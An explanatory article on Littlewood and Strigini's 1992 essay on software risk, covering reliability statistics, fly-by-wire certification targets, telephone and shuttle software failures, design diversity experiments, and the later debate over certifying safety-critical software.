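# Littlewood and Strigini's "The Risks of Software" (Scientific American, 1992)

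## What the article said in 1992 and the failures it used as examples

"The Risks of Software", by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, is about how far anyone can trust a computer program when lives depend on it. It appeared in the November 1992 issue of Scientific American, a monthly for general readers. Littlewood ran the Centre for Software Reliability at City University in London, which he had founded. Strigini, according to the biographical notes in Littlewood and Strigini's *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), was then a researcher at an institute of Italy's National Research Council in Pisa; he joined Littlewood's centre in 1995. Both men worked on how to justify a numerical estimate of the chance that a program will fail. They set out their technical case for specialists in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993).

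*The Risks of Software* states its thesis in the two sentences under its title: "An inherent uncertainty in reliability may mean limiting a computer's role", especially where software is critical for safety. "Inherent" means that doubt remains even after programmers have done their best and removed every bug they found, and for some uses that doubt is too large to accept. This is a stronger claim than that programs have bugs, which everyone knew in 1992. A given program might be good enough, but if nobody can show that it is, the remedy has to include deciding where to use computers, as well as finding better ways to write programs for them.

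Littlewood and Strigini's worry would remain even if every software project finished on time. The more common complaint is about delays and cancellations, which W. Wayt Gibbs, a staff writer at the magazine, took up two years later in *Software's Chronic Crisis* (1994). He reported that for every six large systems that go into operation, developers cancel two others, and that the average project overruns its schedule by half.

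### Faults, failures and probability

A fault, or bug, is a defect in a program. A failure is an occasion when the running system does not do what it should. A fault causes a failure only when particular conditions trigger it, so a program can contain a fault and still work. For example, a program that counts days in a two-byte number with a maximum value of 32,767 contains a fault from the first day, but it works for nearly ninety years, and then every copy fails at once.

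Engineers measure reliability in one of two ways, depending on how people use the system. For a system that runs continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, they use the failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. A rate of 10^-4 per hour means one expected failure in ten thousand hours. For a system that sits idle until needed, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, the more useful measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when needed. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year and that probability is one in a thousand, engineers would expect one failed shutdown in a thousand years.

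Both measures come from hardware, where probability is useful because parts corrode, crack and burn out at times nobody can predict exactly. Software doesn't wear out. A program that adds two numbers correctly today will still add them correctly after a million repetitions, as long as the computer works. In their 2000 survey, Littlewood and Strigini call software "pure design", meaning that its unreliability always comes from design faults, which result from mistakes in somebody's thinking.

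Engineers usually guard against failure by installing a spare computer. The spare protects against a burnt-out chip in the first computer, but not against a design fault in a program that both run, because it has the same fault and will meet the same conditions.

"The Risks of Software" treats software failure as a matter of probability, even though programs are deterministic. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a program without faults will never fail, and that one that failed on an exact combination of input, stored values and timing will fail on it again until someone removes the fault. But the people relying on the program can't predict which inputs will arrive, and they don't know which of those inputs would cause a failure. If they knew which inputs would do so, they would use that knowledge to fix the fault.

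Part of the uncertainty comes from inputs arriving in an irregular order, and part comes from what the engineers don't know about their own program. Probability covers both, but the second part is more troublesome because care alone doesn't reduce it.

The same survey attributes the large number of design faults to novelty, difficulty and complexity, which tend to occur together. Designers use software to attempt things that older technology could not do, so they have little experience of earlier systems to learn from. Other branches of engineering mostly move by small steps, and big ones are dangerous there too. Rolls-Royce's attempt to make turbine blades from new materials led to its insolvency and nationalisation in 1971. Big steps are common in software, and the resulting programs are often too large for any one person to claim to understand completely.

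### Fly-by-wire and one failure in a billion hours

In 1992, the best-known civil example of safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure can kill or injure people, was in the Airbus A320, which had entered service in 1988. In older airliners, cables and rods connect the pilot's control column to the hydraulic machinery that moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The A320 was the first airliner to use digital computers for this, an arrangement called fly-by-wire. When the pilot moves a small stick beside the seat, sensors turn the movement into an electrical signal, and the computers work out how far each surface should move and send commands to the hydraulics. In normal flight, the software also limits these commands. For example, it will not command a climb so steep that the wings stall, however hard the pilot pulls the stick.

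Airbus used five computers of two different types to share control of pitch and roll. Separate teams wrote their software, in the hope that the programs would not fail together. Engineers call this design diversity. Airbus also kept mechanical connections to the rudder and tailplane trim, which were enough to hold the aircraft steady for a while if every computer stopped.

How reliable does such a system have to be? Airworthiness rules in the United States and Europe required that any failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", and the regulators' guidance put a number on the phrase: about 10^-9 per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. The number has a fairly homely origin. Accident records showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those seemed to come from failures of the aircraft's systems, which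 gives one per ten million hours, and new designs should do no worse. The regulators then supposed that an airliner might have about a hundred distinct ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them:

10^-6 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per hour.

The derivation starts from an accident rate that the public had more or less tolerated and reduces it using two round numbers, one of which (the hundred) is simply an assumption. It does not depend on what engineers can build or demonstrate. The resulting limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever the cause. People later disagreed about how regulators should apply it to the software inside the system.

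The figure looks absurdly strict for a single aircraft. It looks less so for a fleet. Suppose an airliner sells well and 1,000 of them fly 3,000 hours a year each for 25 years. Together they fly 75 million hours. If one particular catastrophic failure occurs at exactly the permitted rate, the expected number over the whole life of the fleet is

75,000,000 × 10^-9 = 0.075,

which means about a 7% chance that it ever happens to any of them. Now let the flight controls be a hundred times worse, with one catastrophic failure in ten million hours. Most people would call that a superb machine, and a test programme of a few thousand hours would almost certainly turn up nothing wrong. The fleet would lose seven or eight aircraft to it. At one failure in a million hours, it would lose 75.

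The calculation is cruder than a real safety analysis because it assumes a constant failure rate and treats every failure as fatal. But it shows why the required reliability has so many nines. A design fault is present in every copy of the program, and a successful aircraft type flies a great many hours in which the fault could be triggered.

### Disrupted telephone service

According to the lines under the article's title, bugs had already "disrupted telephone service" and delayed shuttle launches. The lines include no company names or dates. Two large American telephone failures, in January 1990 and the summer of 1991, were publicly known by November 1992 and fit the first description.

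The 1990 failure hit the long-distance network of AT&T, then the largest long-distance carrier in the United States. The network ran on 114 switching computers, which sent one another short messages about the calls they were setting up. In December 1989 AT&T had loaded a new version of the switching software onto them, which contained a misplaced "break" instruction. In the programming language C, "break" makes a program leave the block of code it is running. The misplaced one made the program leave too large a block and skip steps that it needed. The error caused no harm until two messages from the same neighbouring switch arrived within about a hundredth of a second of each other.

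On the afternoon of 15 January a switch in New York developed a minor hardware problem. As designed, it sent a message that it was taking no calls, reset itself in a few seconds and resumed service. Its first message after the reset caused each neighbouring switch to start updating its records to show New York back in service. Sometimes a second message arrived during the update, and the misplaced instruction caused the program to overwrite data it needed. The neighbour's processor detected the damage and shut down to reset. The backup processor took over with the same program, so another closely spaced pair of messages could shut it down too.

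When the neighbouring switch recovered, it too began sending messages in quick succession, which triggered the same fault in its own neighbours, so each recovery could cause another failure. Switches all over the country went in and out of service for nine hours, until engineers reduced the message traffic enough to break the cycle. Bruce Sterling, in *The Hacker Crackdown*, a 1992 book on computer crime, put the number of uncompleted calls at about seventy million.

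*Software Horror Stories*, a list of failures with their published sources that Tel Aviv University hosts, follows *Time* magazine in blaming the AT&T failure on "an untested code patch". That may be fair, but a laboratory with light traffic would seldom have triggered the fault, which required two messages to arrive a few milliseconds apart while the receiving switch was updating its records. The case also shows that duplication does little to protect against software mistakes. AT&T had duplicated its processors and spread the work over 114 switches, which protected well against broken hardware, but every switch carried the same mistake, and the procedure for recovering from a small failure spread that failure to other switches.

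The other episode came eighteen months later, on 1 and 2 July 1991, when local telephone service broke down in Washington, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and San Francisco. The 1 July failure alone affected about twelve million people, according to Sterling's account, reproduced in *Software Horror Stories*. Company executives and federal regulators at first would not rule out sabotage by hackers. Within the week, DSC Communications of Plano, Texas, acknowledged faults in the software it had written for the computers that route signalling messages between telephone exchanges. The immediate cause of the 1 July failure was one mistyped character in the software for a type of installation that typically needed ten million lines of code.

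A single wrong character in ten million lines is evidence against the common assumption that small engineering mistakes have small effects. A slightly undersized bolt is usually only slightly weak, but a slightly wrong program may do something entirely different from the right one.

### Delayed shuttle launches

The best-documented shuttle case is the first launch attempt, on 10 April 1981. *Columbia* had five flight-control computers. Four ran the same primary program in step, so that the failure of one machine would leave three. The fifth ran a backup program from a different contractor, in case a design fault in the primary program disabled all four. About twenty minutes before the planned launch, the backup computer failed to synchronise with the other four. NASA could not resolve the problem in time and called off the launch, and *Columbia* flew two days later.

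The fault was in the primary program, and it took effect long before anyone noticed. When the first of the four primary computers started up, its software set the starting time for a repeating schedule of tasks. An earlier change had added a small delay to the start-up routine. As a result, if start-up fell within a narrow window, the calculation began from a slightly wrong time, and some of the primary software's work ran one cycle early relative to the rest. The four primary computers still agreed with one another because they all shared the error. But the backup program was designed to ignore data that arrived at unexpected moments, to avoid contamination from a failing primary system, so it ignored data it needed to synchronise.

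The computer scientist Herbert Lin had described the incident in *Scientific American* in December 1985, and *Software Horror Stories* takes its entry from him. The shuttle's real-time software was about 500,000 lines long. Programmers had introduced the error two years before the launch attempt, while fixing another one. It would have appeared once in 67 times on average.

That last figure makes this an unusually clear example, because nobody ever learns the odds for most faults. If each start-up of the computers counts as a demand, the probability of failure on demand from this fault was 1/67, or about 1.5%. That is enormous by any safety standard, but a team that started the system from scratch 46 times would still have had only an even chance of seeing the problem. The fault went undetected through two years of preparation for one of the most closely watched launches in history. Once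 the engineers understood it, their immediate fix was to restart the computers and check that they were synchronized.

Nobody was hurt, and the separately written backup deserves some credit because it exposed a real mismatch. The four identical computers alone would have shown no disagreement. The list also includes, in little detail, problems between hardware and software that delayed several later missions.

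The shuttle and AT&T faults were both introduced by changes to programs that already worked, a repair in one case and a new release in the other. After even a small change, the long record of good service that reassures engineers belongs to a slightly different program. The telephone network had run on its changed version for about a month before the fault was triggered.

### What the authors recommended

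The article's main recommendation, printed under its title, is to limit what computers do where safety depends on their software. Greg Phillips, a captain at the Royal Military College of Canada, wrote about the article in the month it was published, in the 17 November issue of the RISKS Digest (1992), the bulletin of an internet forum where people reported and discussed computer failures. He reported that the article proposed three mechanisms for limiting the risks of computers, but did not list them. He found nothing in it new to regular readers of the forum, but praised it for using language that anyone could understand. He also noted, with some amusement, that it ended by recommending the forum as a place to learn more. Peter Neumann, the forum's moderator, has kept an index of its cases, *Illustrative Risks to the Public*.

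Limiting a computer's role lowers the reliability its software needs. Suppose a reactor must not fail to shut down more than once in a million demands. If a program alone does the job, its probability of failure on demand must be 10^-6 or lower. If a simple shutdown system built from relays, with no software, is added and fails at most once in a thousand demands, the program need only meet the same one-in-a-thousand limit, provided the two fail independently. That condition matters, since both systems might depend on the same broken sensor or the same mistaken idea of how the reactor behaves. Still, a thousandfold reduction in the required reliability leaves a lot of room for error.

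This fits Littlewood's conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". If so, designers have to lower the reliability requirement to a level they can support with evidence, and one way to do that is to limit the software's role.

Such limits do not always last, even when nobody decides to lift them. In 2000, Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of air traffic control. Engineers had traditionally classed its software as not safety-critical because controllers could fall back on manual methods if it failed. As air traffic grew, controllers were becoming less able to manage without the computers.

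## Why testing and other evidence could not show such reliability

The lines under the article's title in Scientific American give its conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. Littlewood and Strigini set out that reasoning in a technical paper of 1993, which grew partly out of a research workshop in October 1990. They asked what evidence could justify believing that a program meets an "ultra-high" requirement, such as the A320's 10^-9 per hour, and examined the available kinds of evidence one at a time.

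### Testing without a failure

The best news a test can bring is that nothing went wrong. Suppose a program fails at unpredictable moments, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then

exp(-rt).

The classical method is to choose a test so long that an inadequate program would almost certainly fail it. For 99% confidence that r is below 10^-9, a program with a rate of exactly 10^-9 should have only a 1% chance of getting through:

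exp(-10^-9 × t) = 0.01, so t = ln(100) ÷ 10^-9 ≈ 4.6 billion hours.

That is about 525,000 years on one computer. The same formula gives quite practical answers for weaker requirements.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | Time on one computer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 per hour | 4,600 | 6 months |
| 10^-4 per hour | 46,000 | 5 years |
| 10^-5 per hour | 460,000 | 53 years |
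| 10^-7 per hour | 46 million | 5,250 years |
| 10^-9 per hour | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years |

Running many copies at once would shorten the test, but a thousand copies would still need 525 years. The fleet of 1,000 airliners in the earlier example flies 75 million hours over its whole life. If none of them ever had the failure in question, the record would support a rate below about 6 × 10^-8 per hour with 99% confidence. That is sixty times the permitted rate, and the evidence would be complete only when the aircraft were due to retire.

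Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, had already published similar arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). They took a requirement ten times stricter, one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight, and calculated that testers should expect to wait ten billion hours for a single failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running.

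Here, 99% confidence means that an inadequate program would have had at most a 1% chance of passing, not that the program has a 99% chance of being good enough. Littlewood and Strigini preferred Bayesian statistics, which gives a direct probability that the program will run for another t hours. But the engineer must first put numbers on what they believed before the test, which statisticians call the prior.

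Take someone who knows nothing about the program and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t0 hours without a failure, high rates have become less believable, because a program with a high rate would probably have failed by now. Bayes's theorem gives each rate r a weight of t0 × exp(-r × t0). Averaging the chance of survival over those weights gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ exp(-rt) × t0 × exp(-r × t0) dr = t0 ÷ (t0 + t).

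A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of lasting that long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of failing in the next hour is about one in a thousand, which is a million times too high for an airliner. It would have to run for a billion hours without failing before it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

Hardly anyone is that ignorant about a program written by a competent team, and Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this prior was unrealistic. So they asked what an engineer would have to believe beforehand for a short test to be enough. In their example, the test lasts 1,000 hours and the target is much easier, an even chance that the program will last a million hours. With one prior that reaches the target, the engineer starts out believing that this chance is 45.8%, and the test raises it to 50%. With another, the engineer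 starts at 49.9%. In both cases the engineer must be almost as confident before the test as after it.

Passing a test is even weaker evidence when the target is a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour. Suppose an engineer thinks a program is equally likely to be excellent, with a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, or merely good, with a rate of 10^-5. An excellent program will almost certainly pass a 1,000-hour test, but a merely good one will pass 99% of the time. A pass therefore raises the engineer's confidence that the program is excellent from 50% to only 50.25%. A test can rule out only failure rates high enough that the program would probably have failed during the test.

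The program may still be excellent, but for years it would look the same as a merely good one. Some complex products are extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until the AT&T failure of January 1990. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, add that software often proves much more reliable than anyone could have claimed from testing it. But people find this out afterwards, from large numbers of copies in service. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, also suspected that requirements like 10^-9 might be several orders of magnitude beyond what programmers can achieve. That claim is harder to support, and the argument about evidence doesn't depend on it.

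### What the arithmetic takes for granted

These calculations are optimistic because they assume that test inputs arrive with the same frequencies and in the same combinations as in real use. Light test traffic, for example, would seldom have triggered the AT&T fault. Reliability also depends on who is using the program. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

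The tester also has to recognise a failure, which means knowing the right answer to every test. A crash is easy to recognise, but detecting a slightly wrong rudder angle may take a second program or a lot of work by hand. Butler and Finelli point out that checking the answer often takes longer than producing it.

Finally, the program must stay the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, as one did in the shuttle's software, and nothing limits how serious the new fault could be. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time again.

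Engineers in other fields can shorten tests by making them harsher. If a beam holds twice its intended load, it will very likely hold the intended load for a long time, because its behaviour changes smoothly as the load increases. In software, one input can succeed while a neighbouring input fails, and there is usually no single stress to increase. Testers can sometimes feed inputs to a program faster than they would arrive in service. In a longer version of their argument, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a month could meet their requirement after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls process ten or more inputs every second, so there is almost no waiting time between inputs to remove.

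### Extrapolating from bugs found and fixed

Programs normally fail in testing, and the intervals between failures tend to lengthen as programmers fix the faults. Reliability growth models fit a curve to those intervals to estimate the program's present failure rate and how it will change. Littlewood had helped to develop such models, and in the 1993 paper he and Strigini defended using them for modest reliability requirements, where engineers could check the predictions against later failures.

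Littlewood and Strigini's example is a command-and-control system whose testers recorded 130 failures. After the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and the model estimated an average of 289 units to the next failure. After the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054 units. The estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold while the total running time grew almost twelvefold.

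Bugs differ greatly in how often they cause trouble. Programmers find and remove the frequent ones early. The rest are harder to find, and removing one of them improves the program less. In 1984, E. N. Adams of IBM reported that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The data were unusual because they included how much customers had used the machines. IBM knew this because it charged by use, as Jones explains in *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020).

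A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years has a failure rate of about 2.3 × 10^-8 per hour. If such a fault in a flight-control program could cause a catastrophe, its rate alone would be more than 20 times the airliner limit. A tester with one machine would expect to wait 5,000 years to see it. Adams's data also suggested that repairs to some large systems eventually stop helping, because the next one is as likely to make the program worse as better.

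Butler and Finelli calculated what would happen if a growth model held all the way to the target. They used an experiment in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. Extending the fitted line, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the five other programs in the experiment, the figures ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Nobody knows whether the line stays straight that far, so these figures are not serious forecasts. Even if it does, the method would still require the lengthy testing it was supposed to avoid.

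### Several programs for the same task

Design diversity promised a way round the problem through multiplication. Three teams write three programs, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together on a given run is about

3 × (10^-6)^2 = 3 × 10^-12.

Butler and Finelli calculate that if three programs fail independently, their combined chance of failure is about 10^-8 per hour at one run per second. Engineers could then meet an extremely strict reliability target by testing each program only to a moderate one. Without independence, the combined chance of failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

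Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in January 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Nine programs came from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

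Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson's statistical result implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 cases in which two or more programs failed. They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the difference between 1,255 and 126 was far larger than that level required.

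Some of the shared mistakes came from geometry. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The students made the same mistakes without copying from one another, because they found the same parts of the problem difficult.

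This can produce joint failures even when the teams work in isolation, as Littlewood and D. R. Miller had shown mathematically in 1989. Suppose one input in a thousand is hard, and each program has a one-in-ten chance of getting a hard input wrong but never gets an easy one wrong. Each program then fails on one input in 10,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 100 million. They actually do so on one in 100,000, because one program fails only on hard inputs, and on those the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing too.

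Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper was fairly careful about its scope. The experiment covered one problem, the programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers could not calculate the benefit of diversity by assuming that the programs failed independently, not that diversity was useless.

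A recent repetition supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the old specification to AI coding agents and tested 48 of the resulting programs, in three programming languages, on a million cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle passing through all three, which can be much larger than necessary. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but the worst groups failed 419 times.

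Butler and Finelli argued that even a better experiment could not establish independence at the level an airliner needs. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in ten million. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about a thousand times less often. Yet testers could run the system for a hundred years and probably see no joint failure, which they might well take as proof of independence. Experiments of practical length can show that programs fail together too often, but not that joint failures are rare enough.

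### Good practice and proof

Butler and Finelli mostly considered what people can learn by running programs and counting failures. They thought any choice between diversity and formal proof at these levels of reliability would have to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. Littlewood and Strigini examined that reasoning further and asked how much confidence it could justify.

One such argument is that a good team used good methods. Suppose a development method has produced n programs and all of them met the requirement. Starting from ignorance about the method, the probability that the next program will meet it too is

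(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

After ten successes out of ten, the probability that the next program succeeds is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it falls short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the first ten programs are known to have met a requirement such as 10^-9 and that the new project is the same kind of task as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini asked how similar writing an automatic landing system is to writing a fly-by-wire system, which nobody had a way to measure.

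Aircraft certification still relied on good practice. The people who drafted the industry's software guidelines looked for a way to set numerical limits on the probability of software errors but found none they could trust, so they instead described how developers should work and what they should document. Littlewood and Strigini objected that certification still required a very low probability of failure but accepted evidence that could not establish it.

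Formal proof looks more promising because it covers every input at once, but it has two weaknesses. A mathematician, or a program for checking proofs, shows that the code does exactly what a precisely written specification requires. The proof may contain a mistake, in which case the true failure rate could be anything. Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce this problem greatly, and they worried more about the specification. Even if a program provably follows its specification, the specification could be wrong about how an aircraft behaves on a wet runway. Bridge designers allow for such errors by making the bridge stronger than their model requires, but software has no obvious equivalent.

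Littlewood and Strigini allowed that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they thought there were no such problems yet. By 1996, Littlewood treated extremely simple systems with extremely simple tasks as the only possible exception. A convincing argument of this kind would support a failure rate of zero, so nobody would need to demonstrate a rate of 10^-9 by testing.

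### Putting the evidence together

A real project has several of these kinds of evidence at once, such as a good team, a long test and perhaps a second program. Bayesian statistics can combine them by taking the record of earlier projects as the prior and updating it with the test results. Strigini and Fenton illustrate this with invented starting figures and a requirement of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. A program from a mediocre process starts with a 21% risk of missing the requirement, and passing 10,000 tests reduces this to 5%. With a better process, the risk starts at 5% and falls to 1%.

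Combining evidence therefore helps by a useful amount. But in that example, the number of tests is about in proportion to the strictness of the requirement. For an airliner, a 10,000-hour test is 100,000 times shorter than the billion hours in the requirement, and the prior would have to make up nearly all of the difference. Littlewood and Strigini expected that better ways of combining evidence would only slightly raise the reliability levels that engineers could justify.

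The alternative was to require less reliability from the software. Under draft guidance from 1991, British nuclear inspectors were never to assume a probability of failure on demand below 10^-4 for safety-critical software. The computerised protection system at the Sizewell B reactor originally had to achieve a probability below that figure. According to Littlewood, people doubted that anyone could demonstrate this, so analysts re-examined the safety case for the whole reactor and found that 10^-3 would be enough. About 4,600 realistic demands in a row without a failure would give 99% confidence that the system met the 10^-3 requirement.

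## How the argument was received and what has changed since

There is little public record of how readers received the article. Phillips's notice in the RISKS Digest was a few sentences long. Gibbs cited the article once, in September 1994, in a passage about Clementine, a satellite that the US Defense Department and NASA had sent to the Moon. Clementine's software had passed the department's strict and expensive tests, but when controllers told the satellite to aim at the Moon, a bug made it fire its thrusters for 11 minutes. It ran out of fuel and missed a planned rendezvous with an asteroid. Gibbs cited Littlewood and Strigini for the point that such errors are hard to find because they often occur only under particular conditions. Neither mention shows that the article changed how anyone built or certified software.

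The subject reached a wider British audience in October 1993, when the BBC's evening news covered a Health and Safety Executive report on Sizewell B. The report called the reactor's software "of a high quality" but expressed doubt that it could achieve the safety levels claimed for it. Jonathan Bowen of Oxford University described the broadcast in the Risks Digest's *Volume 15, Issue 13* (1993), but did not mention "The Risks of Software".

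The 1993 technical paper drew a more substantial response from specialists. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), written for a safety engineers' newsletter. Much of the debate concerned how regulators approve software for airliners.

### Certification without a failure rate

In 1992 RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published DO-178B, the guidelines that most developers of airliner software follow to get it approved. Developers assign each program a level by how much harm its failure could do, then meet a list of objectives for that level, such as tracing requirements through to the code. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) counts 71 objectives for the most critical software in the 2011 revision, DO-178C, and 26 for Level D, the least demanding level it lists. Developers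 don't have to measure a failure rate at any level.

DO-178C includes a warning that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Daniels and Tudor quote this with approval in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022).

There is a good case for this approach. If regulators demanded proof of 10^-9, manufacturers would probably supply it using assumptions that no inspector could check, whereas inspectors can check whether a team tested each requirement and kept its records in order. Mike DeWalt of the US Federal Aviation Administration described choosing one function, such as control of the left aileron, and following it all the way through testing. The guidelines keep the limit for the aircraft's systems and omit only a figure for the software, which would be a guess.

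Some regulators acknowledged the gap this left. Brian Perry, who headed avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitted that the authority could not fully verify that the A320's software had no errors. "It's not satisfactory, but it's a fact of life," he said. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) quotes both officials, so their remarks predate the article and concern certification under an earlier version of the guidelines. Perry also conceded less than Littlewood and Strigini wanted. A program with errors can still fail rarely enough, but nobody could verify that either.

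### Two opposite conclusions

By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were hearing two opposite conclusions. Some practitioners they respected rejected probabilities for design faults altogether. These practitioners were unhappy with existing certification and wanted better practices, but thought that demanding a number wasted money and tempted engineers to delude themselves. Others used the 1993 argument to defend existing certification, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate 10^-9, the people who wrote DO-178B were right not to ask for it.

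Littlewood and Strigini replied that the two groups disagreed about which practices make an approved system more likely to have few enough accidents, a question that only probability could settle. They also argued that it was still worth asking whether a system meets the 10^-9 requirement, even when the evidence is weak. If the analysis leaves engineers with little confidence in a flight-control system before it enters service, that is useful to know, because regulators can then refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or set a less strict requirement for its first years. The last is a political decision about acceptable risk, and the 1993 paper had called for treating it as one.

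Daniels and Tudor later combined parts of both positions, rejecting the statistics and defending the guidelines. They mainly object to the assumption that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. If a program mishandles 29 February, an engineer who starts it on 1 March 2016 will have seen 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it will fail the next day.

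The example is a good one, but it doesn't make probability meaningless. The date is one of the program's inputs, and a four-year test without a leap day does not represent real use. In *Safety-Critical Systems*, Thomas (2017) gives such critics the same answer Littlewood and Strigini gave, that the probability reflects people's uncertainty about the inputs and the program. But Daniels and Tudor are right that it is very hard for engineers to list everything in a program's environment that could affect it. This makes long tests less convincing, which if anything strengthens the 1993 argument.

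A more recent approach is to include this doubt in the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the result of one test depend on the result before it. Consider a program that fails on 1% of demands. If its failures are independent, its chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004.

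If failures cluster as strongly as possible, every later test gives the same result as the first, and the chance of passing all 1,000 is 99%. Real programs presumably fall between this extreme and independence. Salako and Zhao ask assessors how strongly they doubt independence, then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with their answers. Applied to a nuclear protection system, their method suggests that assuming independence can give extremely optimistic results. The assumption is more reasonable for a system that seldom has to act and returns to the same state between demands.

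### Limits that move

People who agreed with the 1993 paper often cited it for a fixed limit, such as a probability of failure on demand of 10^-4 or 10^-5, below which nobody could make a credible claim. Littlewood and Strigini said they had never set one. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They thought it would be absurd to apply the same limit to a nuclear protection system, which might need only a few lines of code and no operating system, and to air traffic control, which involves large networks of computers and people.

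Faster computers have made longer tests possible. To support a probability of failure on demand of 10^-6 with 99% confidence, testers need about 4.6 million demands without a failure. A thousand computers that each take ten seconds to simulate a demand could finish in 13 hours. But the engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that checks each answer. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out the conditions that trigger a fault. If it does, the software being tested would pass however long the test ran, so this doubt would remain after 4.6 million successes.

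Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. According to the 2011 review, Sizewell B's protection system had needed a probability of failure on demand of 10^-7, and the one for the UK EPR, a reactor then proposed for Britain, needed 10^-9. The first figure seems to conflict with the 10^-3 that analysts accepted for Sizewell B's computerised system, but it probably applied to the reactor's protection as a whole, which included a second system that did not depend on software. Thomas notes that nuclear regulators in several countries had agreed to treat any claim below 10^-4 for a single software-based system with "extreme caution". He also mentions reports of railway signalling requirements as strict as 10^-12 per hour.

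Littlewood and Strigini were most disappointed by how little anyone had learned from two decades of experience. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends stricter practices for more critical software, but its users still did not agree on how reliable those practices made a program. No one collected figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

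### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Strigini said that if they were rewriting the 1993 paper, they would put more emphasis on confidence. Reviews and proofs are ways of finding faults or showing that there are none, so they support a claim that the program has no relevant faults better than they support a particular failure rate. The chance that this claim is true is called the program's probability of perfection. "Perfect" here means free of faults that could cause the kind of failure in question, so a flight-control program with a misspelt maintenance message could still be perfect.

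Rushby and colleagues use this probability to explain how certification might work. Let p be the chance that the program is fault-free, and let q be the chance that it fails on any one flight if it is faulty. The chance that it completes n flights without failing is

p + (1 - p) × (1 - q)^n.

The first term does not shrink as n grows. Suppose p is 90% and a faulty program would fail once in 1,000 flights. The chance of 1,000 flights without a failure is

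0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.937.

The chance of completing a million flights without a failure is still 90%, compared with only 37% for a program known to fail on average once in a million flights.

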